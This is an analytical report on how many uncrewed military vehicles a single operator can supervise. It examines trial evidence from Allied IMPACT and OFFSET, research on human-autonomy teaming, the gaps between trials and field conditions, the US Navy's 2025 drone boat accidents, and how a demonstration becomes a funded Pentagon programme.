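Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States developed Allied IMPACT through the Technical Cooperation Program, which lets their defence laboratories share research. They combined 22 components from 14 organisations into a system for controlling very different machines, a task Commander Paul Hornsby compared to getting "lions, tigers and bears to hunt as one species". Preparatory events began in 2016 and took place in Britain, the United States and Australia. In November 2018, the five countries took the system to Autonomous Warrior 2018, an exercise at Jervis Bay on Australia's east coast. More than 100 scientists took part.

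In a two-part evaluation, one operator managed 17 uncrewed vehicles in the air, at sea and on land. Six were live and 11 were simulated.

| | Live trials | Simulated trials |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | 6 | 7 |
| At the controls | An experienced Allied IMPACT operator | Military experts |
| Scenario | Stopping smugglers, protecting a unit or defending a base | One hour combining elements of all three, with 35 tasks |
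| What the experts contributed | Seven experts watched, commented and rated the system | They used the system, and the researchers recorded performance and opinions |

The performance figures that Pongracic and colleagues report probably come from the simulated trials. They do not say which trials produced each figure, but they list objective measurements only in the plan for the simulated ones. On average, operators completed more than 92% of the mission. If that means 92% of the 35 tasks, they left fewer than three undone in an hour. Their average response time was 100.5 seconds for intruders (with a spread of 28.3 seconds) and 69 seconds for a commander's questions (with a spread of 45 seconds). More than 95% of their answers were correct.

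Whether those times are good enough depends on the threat. A boat travelling at 30 knots covers about 1.5 kilometres in 100 seconds. That delay may be harmless if a sensor detects the boat ten kilometres away, but serious if the boat first appears inside a harbour.

Six of the seven experts saw great value in the concept for future uncrewed operations, and six thought it could reduce the number of people needed. All seven thought it could speed up responses to new events. They rated situation awareness as high and workload as acceptable, although operators dropped some of the less valuable tasks when busy. Trust in the system varied, which Pongracic and colleagues attribute to the system's immaturity, the experts' limited understanding of it, or both. One expert wrote that people would need more practice to become proficient and learn to trust it.

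The trials show that laboratories from five countries could connect their software and vehicles, and that military experts could use the combined system for an hour in simulation. They provide much less evidence about how many people a unit would need. The evaluation that Pongracic and colleagues describe had no comparison group doing the same tasks with existing equipment, so the faster responses and smaller crews are the experts' predictions. The sample of seven experts was also very small. Even if they had been chosen at random, six favourable answers out of seven would be compatible with anything from about 42% to almost 100% of such experts agreeing. The live trials were further limited because an experienced operator ran the system while the military experts watched.

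Pongracic and colleagues presented the exercise's results at an Australian defence science symposium in November 2019, and the five-nation project issued its final report in 2020. In 2021, Calhoun and colleagues still described the American station as a prototype. They called for more research on two-way communication between operator and machine, and on the operator's ability to direct the software in more complex missions. They also used the station to test a set of design questions that experts in transport planning had written for other systems. The questions covered the station's main features, and Calhoun and colleagues concluded that they would help designers of other control stations for uncrewed vehicles. A later project can use the reports and design guidance even if it never adopts the software.

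Britain was also developing MAPLE, a naval command system for uncrewed vehicles. Its developers assumed that a ship would benefit from these vehicles only if its operators' workload did not rise. MAPLE's fourth phase ended with demonstrations in May 2019, and the team then turned to planning how to put such a system into service.

### A hundred robots at Fort Campbell

OFFSET's sixth and final field exercise took place in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. Two members of the Raytheon-led team took turns as swarm commander. Both had helped develop the system and normally used it three to eight hours a week. The researchers collected workload data over 12 shifts, starting on 11 November. Because of rain that day, the team worked in a hotel conference room, where the commanders directed only simulated vehicles. Later shifts took place in the town with real vehicles,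 usually mixed with simulated ones.

Every five seconds, software estimated the commander's workload on a scale from 0 to 100, using signs such as heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. Scores of 60 or more counted as overload, and 377 of the 12,181 usable estimates (3.1%) reached that level, equivalent to about half an hour in 17 hours. Adams and colleagues report 3.2%, apparently because they divided by the number of normal estimates instead of the total. Overload occurred in eight of the 12 shifts but was usually brief.

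The longest unbroken spell lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. It occurred while the radio network was failing, not during a large attack or in crowded airspace. The commander was trying to give orders to 30 simulated vehicles while the team restarted parts of the system.

The number of vehicles was generally a poor indicator of workload. The table lists eight of the 12 shifts and the share of each shift's estimates that fell in the overload range.

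| Shift in November 2021 | Vehicles available | Overload |
|---|---|---|
| 11th, 3 p.m., in the hotel | 26 simulated | 9.5% |
| 12th, morning | 55 real, 25 simulated | 3.3% |
| 13th, afternoon | 74 real, 20 simulated | 2.2% |
| 16th, with official visitors | 91 real, 30 simulated | 7.7% |
| 17th, noon, with network failures | Up to 118 real or 125 simulated | 6.1% |
| 17th, 2 p.m. | 31 real | 0% |
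| 18th, morning | 27 real | 2.3% |
| 18th, afternoon, two commanders | 140 real, 50 simulated | 0% for the one measured |

The highest share came from a shift with only 26 vehicles, all simulated. The largest swarm produced no measured overload, but two commanders had divided the town between them. The commander whose workload the researchers measured said sharing the job made it easier, while the other felt busier because they had to coordinate.

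Staging the demonstration for visitors also made the commander's work harder than the system alone required. On 16 November the team wanted to launch every working vehicle at once and keep as many as possible moving while visitors watched. During those 35 minutes, 16.2% of the estimates were in the overload range, compared with 4.7% afterwards. Commanders normally gave blocked vehicles time to free themselves, but this time the commander stepped in early to get the swarm moving and so had to call more plays.

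Both commanders said that choosing individual vehicles by hand added to their workload. One felt "red lined" when they couldn't trust the dispatcher to choose. In some shifts the dispatcher assigned real and simulated aircraft to the same play, and launching a real one by mistake could have endangered the safety crew. The commander had to search the staging area for simulated aircraft and could focus on little else. On another occasion, position reports arrived at least half a minute late. "We were flying blind," the commander said. One person can direct many vehicles through plays only if the software can choose vehicles sensibly and report where they are.

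The workload figures are uncertain. The commanders could not wear an eye tracker under the headset, so the researchers estimated visual workload from a model of one person supervising one aircraft. Visual workload was probably an important part of the job, and the model may have understated it. Stress raised the commanders' heart and breathing rates, which seems to have made their physical workload look too high. Their own ratings averaged 33 out of 100, below the software's average of about 47. The 3.1% is a rough estimate, and it describes two very experienced users.

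Adams and colleagues answer "Yes!" to the question in their paper's title, but the shifts they describe do not show one person keeping 100 real robots busy at once. On the day with visitors, the commander used 74 different real vehicles in the first 35 minutes. The total reached 103 by the end of the shift, but this included simulated vehicles, and the 103 were not all active at once. The next day, one commander had more than 100 vehicles working at the same time, all of them simulated. The shifts do show one person directing a very large mixed swarm for hours.

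Other people also helped the commander by swapping batteries, watching for hazards and walking through the launch area to "revive" aircraft that the exercise had ruled out of action. A team member often told the commander which play to call and where, so the commander did not do all the planning. Printed markers stood in for people, bombs and clues, which simplified the robots' task. Adams and colleagues expect that mistakes in recognising real objects could add to a commander's workload.

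Despite these limits, the field exercise supports the case for plays. Adams pointed out in Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* that one person could not have driven this many vehicles individually. The commanders stayed below the overload threshold most of the time, even in cold weather and high wind and with equipment that kept breaking. The hardest moments came when they had to do work that the software normally did.

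### Orders in plain language

An operator who gives orders through a system's menus has to learn them first. In January 2026 the Pentagon began a contest for software for commanding mixed groups of uncrewed vehicles in ordinary language. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) announced up to $100 million in awards for an "orchestrator" that could turn voice, text or touch commands into instructions for vehicles from any manufacturer. The unit, which brings commercial technology into the US armed forces, ran the contest with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. Defense One (2026) described the group as essentially a new name for Replicator, a programme to buy thousands of drones quickly that had missed an important delivery goal.

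Entrants had to pass a series of increasingly difficult trials, called sprints, alongside military operators. A company that failed one sprint could not enter the next, and the Pentagon promised immediate follow-on contracts to those that succeeded. The Pentagon at least tried to connect the demonstration to a purchase from the start, which a NATO research group could not do.

According to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026), the Pentagon also wanted any service member to be able to give the orders without special training as a remote pilot. OFFSET's commanders, by contrast, had spent four years with the project by its last exercise.

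DELCON's operator had already used voice control in 2009, but accepting ordinary sentences is harder. A play has a fixed name and known settings, while an order such as "watch the bridge until dark and stay away from the village" leaves the software to decide which bridge to watch, how many aircraft to send and how far to stay from the village. If it guesses, the operator needs to see the guess before the aircraft leave, and checking it may use up some of the time saved by speaking. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led the warfare group, said the human must always clearly understand what the system was doing and why. That would require displays like those in IMPACT as well as good speech recognition.

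Speaking can also interfere with an operator's other work. Both OFFSET commanders said talking to teammates added to their workload, especially when someone switched quickly between asking for information and for new tasks. Their estimated speech workload was often in the overload range during the longest period at Fort Campbell. An operator who has to talk to a commander, a safety crew and a swarm at the same time may prefer to type or press an icon.

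MeriTalk's *DoD Seeks Proposals for Autonomous Drone Swarm Initiative* describes another set of swarm trials the Pentagon was planning that year. Under a programme called Swarm Forge, operators and companies would develop equipment, software and tactics together at quarterly events called Crucibles. The programme aimed to produce complete swarm packages, including tactics, ready to pass to units within 90 days. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing drone swarm crucible* (2026), its request for proposals called for both "minimal operator intervention" and "meaningful human command". The two are compatible if an operator gives few orders and understands what will follow from each, but not if the operator has to approve every target. TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice controlled AI drones* noted that true military swarming was still largely unproven in combat.

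TechRadar described the orchestrator contest as lasting six months, but it was still running after ten. On 19 November 2026 the Pentagon announced that the project had advanced and that it would publish the results when the contest ended. The announcement, as reported in Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), said the software would reduce operators' workload but did not include workload measurements, the number of vehicles per operator or how often the software misinterpreted an order.

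## What trials leave out of field conditions

The organisers of a trial choose the place, the operators, the length of the mission and the people who stand by to help. A unit on operations has much less choice, and it faces an enemy who wants its vehicles to fail. A ratio of operators to vehicles that works in a trial may therefore not work in the field. Most experiments have used simulators, so they help little in predicting the difference.

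### Where the evidence comes from

Researchers call people and machines a "human-autonomy team" when they share a task and adjust to one another while doing it. Thomas O'Neill and colleagues reviewed experiments on such teams in *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (2020). All 76 articles they found described simulations, and 57 of these simulated military or emergency tasks. The reviewers would have accepted field studies, but none met their criteria, perhaps partly because they excluded experiments with physical robots.

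The teams in the articles O'Neill and colleagues reviewed were much simpler than a military unit. In 45 articles, one person worked with one machine, and only one article had several people working with several machines. In some experiments a hidden person played the part of the machine, so there was no real software to fail. The teams generally had no history together and worked for a short time. Even in these simpler conditions, all-human teams almost always outperformed teams that included a machine.

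In 2021 the US Air Force Research Laboratory asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, to examine how people and AI could work together in future operations. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) concluded from 30 years of research that people struggle to monitor complex automation, and expected this to continue even as AI improved. In the committee's judgement, a person and an AI system will do better together than either would alone only if the person can:

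- understand and predict what the system will do
- trust it to the right degree
- make accurate decisions using its output
- control it in time

A trial that records only whether the mission succeeded doesn't test these conditions. The committee set out 57 research objectives for the next 15 years and called them prerequisites for introducing AI safely into critical operations. Its instructions excluded robots and the teaming of crewed and uncrewed aircraft, so its findings apply only indirectly to supervising drones.

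Later reviews cover more recent experiments, but most of these also took place in artificial settings. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) covers 54 experiments, of which 29 used experimental or simulated set-ups, 17 used commercial games such as *Overcooked*, six used purpose-built games and two took place in education. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) covers 104 studies and reports a shift since 2020 towards applied work with higher stakes. About 12% of the studies concerned aviation or defence, but the review sorted studies by subject, so a simulated drone mission on a university computer could count as defence. It too calls for longer studies in real working conditions.

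### Who takes part

Experiments on supervising several vehicles may use participants with no connection to the armed forces. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* (2024) used 32 volunteers, recruited through a Facebook advertisement, who guided simulated aircraft past enemy fire. Research on civilian uses of AI has a similar weakness. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how people rely on AI advice, found that most studies used novices and about a third used a simulated AI.

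Demonstrations can use operators who know the system unusually well, as at OFFSET's last exercise, where the commanders had helped develop it. A unit's operators would usually have less expertise than those commanders but more than novices, because they would have taken a formal course but not helped design the software. It is hard to say whether results from novices will overstate or understate how well a unit would perform. Novices lack practice, which O'Neill and colleagues found generally helps, but they are also rested and have no other tasks.

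*Robots in the moral loop* (2025) followed 62 military cadets who worked with an assistant for three months as part of a course. The assistant was a robot for 41 of them and a person for the other 21, and both gave the same help with tasks such as checking targets. It is presented as a field study, although the cadets worked in a realistic mock-up of a command centre. It gives a better picture of how people get used to a machine than a single session would, but the machine was a single adviser rather than a group of vehicles.

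Users' practice with a system can become out of date when its software changes. Kargarnovin and colleagues describe experiments by Bansal and colleagues in which updates that made an AI system more accurate could make the human-AI team perform worse, because users had learned to predict when the old version would fail and the update changed the pattern. A trial with a single version of the software cannot reveal this problem, but a unit may have to adapt to a new version during a deployment.

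### Short missions with many events

Xu and colleagues' pilots supervised drones for seven minutes at a time, and the simulated trials at Autonomous Warrior 2018 lasted an hour, but large military drones can stay in the air for a day or more. Tvaryanas (2006) reviewed the effects of long flights on operators for the US Air Force in *Human Factors Considerations in Migration of Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Operator Control*. In one study of Predator crews, reaction times rose by 7% to 18% over an eight-hour shift, and 92% of the operators reported moderate to total boredom. An Army experiment compared flights of three hours with flights of eight to ten hours. At night, crews on the longer flights became significantly worse at detecting and recognising targets, while those on the shorter flights did not.

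Scripted trials can also keep operators busier than a real mission would. The hour at Autonomous Warrior contained 35 tasks, or about one every 100 seconds. That pace tests whether an operator can keep up, but it is a poor test of whether someone who has watched empty sea since midnight will notice a boat at five in the morning. In the studies that Tvaryanas reviewed, attention usually began to slip within 20 to 35 minutes of starting a monitoring task. A supervisor who performs well in a busy trial may therefore do worse on a quiet mission, even though it involves less work.

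Long missions also require handovers. A crew going off shift has to explain what each vehicle is doing, which faults it has developed and what the commander has asked for. Tvaryanas reported that transfers of control had contributed to several drone accidents, but found no human factors studies of such transfers. A trial that ends before the first shift change does not test this risk.

### Slow and unreliable radio links

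A demonstration on a test range can use a short, direct radio link. Beyond the horizon, signals have to pass through a satellite or another aircraft, which can delay them by a second or more. According to Tvaryanas, when the delay exceeds one second, operators no longer get the immediate feedback they need for effective manual control. Finding and tracking targets also becomes harder when the picture is more than two seconds old or updates less than twice a second.

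Delays matter less under supervisory control, but the supervisor may still need to take manual control if an aircraft is damaged or has to use a weapon close to friendly troops. A slow link therefore does the most harm when automation can no longer manage the situation. Tvaryanas suggested handing the aircraft to a closer control station, which shortens the delay but requires another crew.

Delays also make a supervisor's map less accurate. OFFSET's commander sometimes received positions at least half a minute old. An aircraft flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers more than 800 metres in that time, enough to reach a different street or cross into another unit's airspace.

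### An enemy who jams and deceives

Jammers, now common in Ukraine, can disrupt every radio link in an area at once, whereas bad weather might disrupt only one vehicle's link. The basic fan-out formula doesn't account for simultaneous losses. If four search aircraft lose contact together and each needs 20 seconds of attention when contact returns, the last one waits a minute before the operator starts on it. If the operator needs a minute to work out what happened to each aircraft, the last one waits three minutes. This delay might hardly show in an average over the whole mission.

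Deception can be more dangerous than jamming because the operator may not realise that anything is wrong. A jammed aircraft disappears from the screen or raises an alarm, but one that mistakes a decoy for a truck reports success, and its supervisor moves on to the next task. The National Academies warned that information attacks could give an enemy new ways to undermine AI systems. Their committee also rejected the idea that a person is an independent check on the machine's advice, since errors in the advice affect the person's judgement too.

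Organisers can add a jammer or decoys to a trial, but if the crew knows when the jamming will start, the trial is a better test of the radios than of the supervisor.

### People whom a trial does not count

"One operator" usually refers only to the person at the controls during the mission and leaves out helpers like those at OFFSET's last exercise. Some helpers, such as safety pilots who can take over from the software, may be needed only for the trial. Others, such as the people who change batteries, do work that a unit will also need, so a unit's crew will be larger than one person but probably smaller than the group at the trial.

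The number of people needed grows quickly with large drones. Tvaryanas describes a typical crew of at least two people, one flying the aircraft and the other handling its cameras or other payload, and recommends considering a change of operators after six to ten hours. With eight-hour shifts, keeping one drone on station around the clock takes at least six operators a day. If each person works five shifts a week, covering all 21 weekly shifts takes five people for each of the two jobs, or ten in total.

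Those ten people staff only one control station, and they do not include anyone on leave or in training, the maintainers, the commanders, or the analysts who study the video. Tvaryanas notes that some drones also need manual control for take-off and landing from a station near the airfield, which requires another crew. The unit needs still more operators when one aircraft flies out to relieve another, because both are in the air at once.

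A higher fan-out reduces only part of this total. Suppose four drones have four pilots and four camera operators on each shift, and new software lets one pilot supervise all four drones. The number of pilots falls by three quarters, but the number of people at the controls falls only from eight to five. If the drones also send back more video than before, the unit may have to use the three spare pilots as analysts.

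### The US Navy's drone boat accidents in 2025

The US Navy had two accidents within weeks of each other while testing small uncrewed boats in the summer of 2025. On 23 June, one of the boats suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the support boat's captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention.

The second accident happened in July at a test off California that was meant to showcase the Pentagon's best autonomous boats. David Jeans of Reuters reported that one boat stalled and another ran into it while officials were trying to fix a software fault. The moving boat flew over the stalled boat's deck and landed back in the water. According to The Maritime Executive's *New video shows rare drone on drone boat collision off California*, the stalled boat appeared to be a Corsair, made by Saronic, and the moving one appeared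 to be a GARC, made by BlackSea Technologies. BlackSea had also made the boat in the towing accident.

According to the Reuters story as published by Taiwan News, a person with direct knowledge blamed both accidents on a combination of software failures and human error. The known details fall under three headings:

- **Software.** In July, the first boat stopped unexpectedly, and operators were still diagnosing the fault when the second boat hit it. The video shows the second boat approaching at high speed, but doesn't settle whether its software had detected the boat in its path.
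- **Communication.** The same person described breakdowns between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. These were failures between programs, so a good radio signal would not necessarily have prevented them. Testing each program separately could easily miss such a problem.
- **Human error.** The towing accident followed what The Maritime Executive quoted as "an inadvertent command" sent by a person. The human part in the July collision is less clear.

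This account of the causes comes from one anonymous person, and the Navy and both companies declined to comment to Reuters, so it is impossible to say how much each cause contributed. The accidents still show how much a count of operators can leave out. The person thrown into the sea was the captain of a support boat, and the July test needed people to diagnose a fault as well as people to supervise boats. If the same people were responsible for both boats in July, the first problem may also have distracted them from the second.

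The accidents did not end the use of either boat maker's products. Novelly (2026) reported in *In apparent first, Navy drone boat rescues helicopter crew downed at sea* that a Saronic boat had carried out a rescue. The following month, Barrett (2026) reported in *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* that the GARC had been used in live-fire training. Seven companies then began testing uncrewed systems at sea in the summer of 2026, according to The Maritime Executive's *Prototype Warfare* (2026). These events are evidence that the boats can do useful work, but they do not show how many boats one person can supervise.

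### What simulation does better

Simulators let researchers give two groups exactly the same mission and change only the display, so any difference in performance probably comes from the display or from chance. Field trials seldom allow this because the weather changes between runs, equipment breaks, and a force may be able to afford only a few days at sea.

A simulator can also present emergencies that are too dangerous to stage with real vehicles or too rare to rely on meeting in real flight. An operator can face ten engine failures in an afternoon without losing an aircraft. *Stress and Workload Assessment in Aviation* (2023) reviewed 48 studies, 35 of which used simulated flights. Some of the experimenters added engine failures, turbulence or poor visibility.

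A simulator can only include emergencies that somebody has thought of, so field trials are better at discovering unexpected failures. The National Academies' committee wanted people to train on simulated surprises, but warned that experiments without real uncertainty would miss something essential. An experimenter studying fleets of boats might not have thought to simulate a mistaken command during a tow. Simulations are better for measuring how people cope with such a failure, and now that the accident has happened, it would be easy to repeat in a simulator with 50 operators and several control panel designs.

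### What a trial should record

A unit can plan very little from a report that one operator successfully supervised four vehicles unless it also knows what help the operator had and how closely the trial conditions matched its own.

| What to record | How a unit could use it |
|---|---|
| Everyone who worked on the trial, with their tasks and hours | To count the whole crew and remove people needed only for the trial |
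| Each operator's training and earlier experience with the system | To judge whether its own soldiers would do as well |
| Who could see the machine's output, and who could overrule it | To reproduce the same division of work |
| The start and end of every intervention, including those by helpers | To calculate neglect and interaction times |
| Radio delays, lost messages and jamming, minute by minute | To compare good periods with bad ones |
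| Shift changes, and performance early and late in each shift | To plan handovers and rest |
| Software versions and any changes during the trial | To know which results still apply after an update |

Published research often omits even basic information. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, examined 86 papers on people working with AI and found that only 20 specified who could see the AI's output. They chose the papers to cover a wide range of arrangements, so the proportion may differ across the field as a whole. Without this information, a reader can't tell whether one person or a roomful of people caught the machine's mistakes.

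The National Academies' committee proposed two further measures that would suit a trial. The first is the "over-promise rate", the share of relevant situations in which the system does less than people expected of it. If operators had been told that aircraft would avoid one another, and the aircraft failed to do so in three of 60 encounters, the rate would be 5%. The second is the ratio of the time needed to resolve an uncertainty to the time available. The average response time to an intruder at Autonomous Warrior is a rough substitute for the time needed. For a 30-knot boat detected ten kilometres away, the ratio is 0.15. At one kilometre it is about 1.5, which means the boat would arrive before the response.

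Detailed logs matter because averages hide the conditions a unit may care about most. Suppose the search aircraft has a good radio link throughout a two-hour trial except for six minutes, when neglect time falls to 40 seconds. Those six minutes hardly change the average. But a unit that expects jamming for half its mission can use the figures from them in the fan-out formula to estimate that one operator can supervise two aircraft, not four. Six minutes is a small sample, so the unit should ask for a longer trial under jamming before settling its crew numbers. It should also record its estimate before deploying, because only a comparison with results in the field can show whether the trial predicted them.

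## From a demonstration to a requirement and a funded programme

Before any unit receives a new system, one of the US armed services must decide that it needs the system, and Congress must provide the right kind of money. This applies even after a successful, fully recorded trial in which one soldier supervises four search aircraft.

### A sponsor, a requirement and a budget line

The system first needs a sponsor, an organisation inside a service that will argue for it against other uses of the money. This is usually a headquarters staff or an office that represents a group of users, such as the infantry. The sponsor writes the requirement, which sets out what units cannot do well enough now and what the new system must achieve. For each important measure, the requirement normally gives a threshold (the lowest acceptable value) and an objective (the value the service would like). For the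 search aircraft, the threshold might be two aircraft per operator and the objective four.

A sponsor can also change what it wants from a programme. In *Move Fast and Scale*, Hicks and Sherman (2026) describe how the Navy downgraded its requirements for a drone meant to scout and strike from aircraft carriers, which eventually became the MQ-25, a refuelling aircraft. Kathleen Hicks was Deputy Secretary of Defense from 2021 to 2025, and Aaron Sherman was her speechwriter. They report a general belief that the Navy's culture had resisted the drone, but accept that the decision may have been right.

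Congress provides research money and procurement money separately, and a service normally cannot use one in place of the other. A laboratory can use research money to build and test four prototypes, but not to equip 50 units. Equipping those units usually requires the system to become a programme of record, with an approved requirement and its own line in the budget.

Hicks and Sherman put the normal cycle of planning, budgeting and appropriating money at two years. If a trial succeeds in November 2026, the budget request for the year starting in October 2027 is nearly complete, so the sponsor has to aim for the year starting in October 2028. If Congress then passes that budget five months late, procurement money arrives in March 2029, 28 months after the trial. During that time, the research team may move to other work and the manufacturer may have no orders. Delays like this are common.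 Between 2011 and 2023, the Pentagon spent nearly five years in total under continuing resolutions, temporary laws that largely limit spending to existing amounts and purposes.

Defence officials call a gap between stages of development a "valley of death". A study that Hicks ordered in 2021 found several: between basic research and advanced development, between a prototype and a programme of record, and between an established programme and production in useful numbers. Hicks and Sherman think these gaps are useful when they filter out weaker ideas, but say that good ideas often fail in them too. The Rapid Defense Experimentation Reserve, a scheme to help projects cross these gaps, initially field-tested 23 projects, and nine (39%) were mature enough to pass to the services. Officials had chosen all 23 for their promise, so the success rate for ordinary laboratory demonstrations is probably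 lower.

### The end of the joint requirements process

From 2003 to 2025, many requirements also went through the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS). The services wrote long justifications for new programmes and sent them through layers of approval at the Joint Staff, as Inside Government Contracts' *JCIDS Rewired* (2025) describes. A sponsor typically wrote one document to show that a gap existed and another to specify how the system filling it had to perform. The Joint Requirements Oversight Council, made up of the services' second-highest officers, reviewed the most important proposals. These reviews gave the Joint Staff a chance to catch equipment that duplicated another service's or could not work with it. Critics found the process slow and rigid.

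In August 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered the Pentagon to dismantle JCIDS within 120 days, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development*. The services now approve most of their own requirements. A November version of the order, the Office of the Secretary of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), sets out the replacement. ("Department of War" has been a second official name for the Department of Defense since September 2025.)

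| Part of the new system | What it does |
|---|---|
| Joint Requirements Oversight Council | Ranks the forces' most important shared problems every year |
| Mission Engineering and Integration Activity | Studies those problems with industry and runs experiments on possible solutions |
| Requirements and Resourcing Alignment Board | Recommends which programmes to start, change or stop |
| Joint Acceleration Reserve | Sets aside part of each budget, starting with fiscal year 2027, for solutions the board supports |

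The Joint Staff still reviews a requirement if the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff gives a legal reason for treating it as joint, but has only 15 days to decide. The services are also rewriting their own rules. The U.S. Air Force's *Interim Air Force Guidance for Requirements Process* (2026) applies until the service finishes its permanent directives and guidebooks.

Under these rules, the Army could approve a requirement for four search aircraft per operator without waiting for the Joint Staff. The aircraft might also do well in one of the new joint experiments and receive money from the reserve, which Feinberg's order describes as a way to address the valley of death. But officials allocate the reserve during the normal yearly budget cycle, so the reform shortens the wait for approval much more than the wait for money. Fewer people outside the Army will also ask whether a Navy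 crew could take over the aircraft, unless the new integration office does.

### Turning "one operator, four vehicles" into a test

A requirement that "one operator shall control four vehicles" must also state the conditions under which the operator does so. Otherwise, a company could pass by having its best engineer watch four aircraft circle an empty field for ten minutes. The numbers below are only examples.

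| Condition | Testable wording | How a poor system could pass without it |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | A soldier who has passed the standard course and did not help develop the system | One of the developers operates it |
| Help | Nobody else gives advice or uses the controls | A colleague points out each problem |
| Task | Find eight of ten vehicles in 200 square kilometres of hills | The aircraft fly but find nothing |
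| Length | A six-hour shift, half of it at night, including a handover | The operator performs well for ten minutes |
| Surprises | Two faults and 30 minutes of jamming, at times the soldier does not know | Nothing goes wrong |
| Control | The soldier responds within 60 seconds when an aircraft needs help, and can say what each one is doing | An aircraft wanders off unnoticed and happens to return |

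With the neglect and waiting times used earlier, one operator could supervise only two search aircraft under jamming. The service must either insist on four and pay for a better autopilot, or accept two and require the others to circle or land safely by themselves. The second option may be cheaper to develop, but the unit will need more operators when it expects jamming.

One successful shift is weak evidence that the system is reliable. To be 80% confident that it will pass at least nine shifts in ten, the service needs 16 passes in a row. A system that passed exactly 90% of the time would do this less than 20% of the time, because 0.9^16 is about 0.185. If the system fails one shift, the service needs 29 shifts in total, or 174 hours of testing. Different soldiers should work the shifts, because 16 passes with one gifted soldier would mainly reflect that soldier's skill.

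Testers must decide what counts as a correct result when autonomous aircraft choose their own routes. The Defense Science Board observed in 2012 that test programmes usually repeat a scripted action and compare the response with a specification. An autonomous aircraft may search a group of valleys in a different order each time and still do a good job. The board wanted testers to judge whether the system achieved the mission's goals, and to include its operators and the commanders who depend on it in the tests.

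### Readiness of the technology and of its users

Programme managers commonly describe a technology's maturity on a nine-point scale of technology readiness levels, which NASA developed. A similar scale, human readiness levels, appears in ANSI/HFES 400, a voluntary American standard published in 2021. The scale rates a system, rather than its users, by how thoroughly designers have fitted it to those users and tested it with them.

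| Level | Technology readiness | Human readiness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scientists have observed the basic principles | Researchers have observed the relevant human abilities and behaviour |
| 4 | Components work together in a laboratory | Designers have modelled the work, tested parts of it and compared options |
| 6 | A prototype works in a relevant environment | The full design for users works in a realistic simulation or real setting |
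| 7 | A prototype works in an operational environment | Representative users have tested the design there with the system's own hardware and software |
| 9 | The system has succeeded in real missions | People use it successfully in the full range of operations, and the force monitors how they perform |

Suppose engineers have flown four search aircraft during a military exercise, with real radios and in bad weather, which puts the technology at about level 7. But the engineers worked the control station themselves, and soldiers have only tried its alert screen on a laptop, so human readiness is about level 4. A service that looked only at the technology level might order the aircraft and discover during training that each station needs two people. Human readiness can also be ahead of the technology. Soldiers may have tested a control station thoroughly in a simulator, reaching human readiness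 level 6, while the autopilot it depends on works only in a laboratory, at technology level 4. That project needs more engineering before anyone buys aircraft.

Human systems integration is the engineering discipline that accounts for crew numbers, skills, training, safety and interfaces in a system's design. Department of Defense Instruction 5000.95, issued in 2022, requires programme managers to plan for it and apply it throughout their programmes. The instruction covers seven areas: human factors engineering, manpower, personnel, training, safety and occupational health, habitability, and force protection and survivability.

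A gain in one of these areas can create a problem in another. Cutting a crew from two operators to one saves manpower, but the remaining operator may need longer training and more experience, and nobody is left to guard the control station. Such problems are much cheaper to find before the service settles the design. A manager can complete the paperwork without changing anything, so the instruction works best when the requirement includes a human performance test that the system can fail.

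### Why autonomy was underused

According to the Defense Science Board's 2012 report, autonomy had few advocates in the requirements process because the services had little experience with autonomous systems. Early programmes set out to show that remotely operated vehicles could gather intelligence. Designers concentrated first on the vehicle, then on the control station, and gave little thought to which of the crew's tasks a computer could take over.

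When troops in Iraq and Afghanistan found new uses for uncrewed vehicles, the software often could not support those uses, so the services added people to work around its limits. The Air Force eventually called staffing its uncrewed aircraft its most critical personnel problem. About a third of the staff supporting those aircraft processed and interpreted the data, so reducing the number of pilots would have solved only part of the problem.

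Contracts made the software hard to improve because the manufacturer typically owned it, and the government had to go back to that company for every upgrade. The board recommended buying the autonomy software separately from the vehicle, with government ownership and published interfaces, so that another company or a laboratory could add to it. For example, a team that had developed a good set of plays could install them on an existing aircraft without first persuading its manufacturer.

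The board also found that no autonomous uncrewed system had completed formal operational testing before reaching the field. Many operators and commanders did not trust such systems to work as intended, which gave the services another reason to keep people doing tasks that software could do.

Four years later, the Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) focused on trust. It argued that designers had to make systems trustworthy and that users had to be able to tell whether a system was still working within its limits. It recommended ten example projects to show users the value of autonomy, since the tight budget discouraged large new programmes. But it said department-wide changes to engineering, testing, doctrine and the workforce were far more important and urgent than any single programme of record.

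Both reports rely on the judgement of experts who heard briefings and reviewed programmes, so they cannot show how many projects each obstacle stopped. Together, their explanations describe a circular problem. A service that has not used a system has little reason to trust it or ask for it, and a project without a service's support may never reach the users who could learn to trust it. More demonstrations can solve this problem only if some of the people watching have the authority to write a requirement.

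### The Army's robotic combat vehicle

The Army's robotic combat vehicle had the backing of such a service. The vehicle followed Wingman, a demonstration by Army and Navy laboratories in the late 2010s that paired an armed, uncrewed Humvee with a crewed one. Five people rode in the crewed vehicle, and two of them drove the robot and operated its gun. Wingman took people out of the most exposed vehicle but did not reduce the number of people needed.

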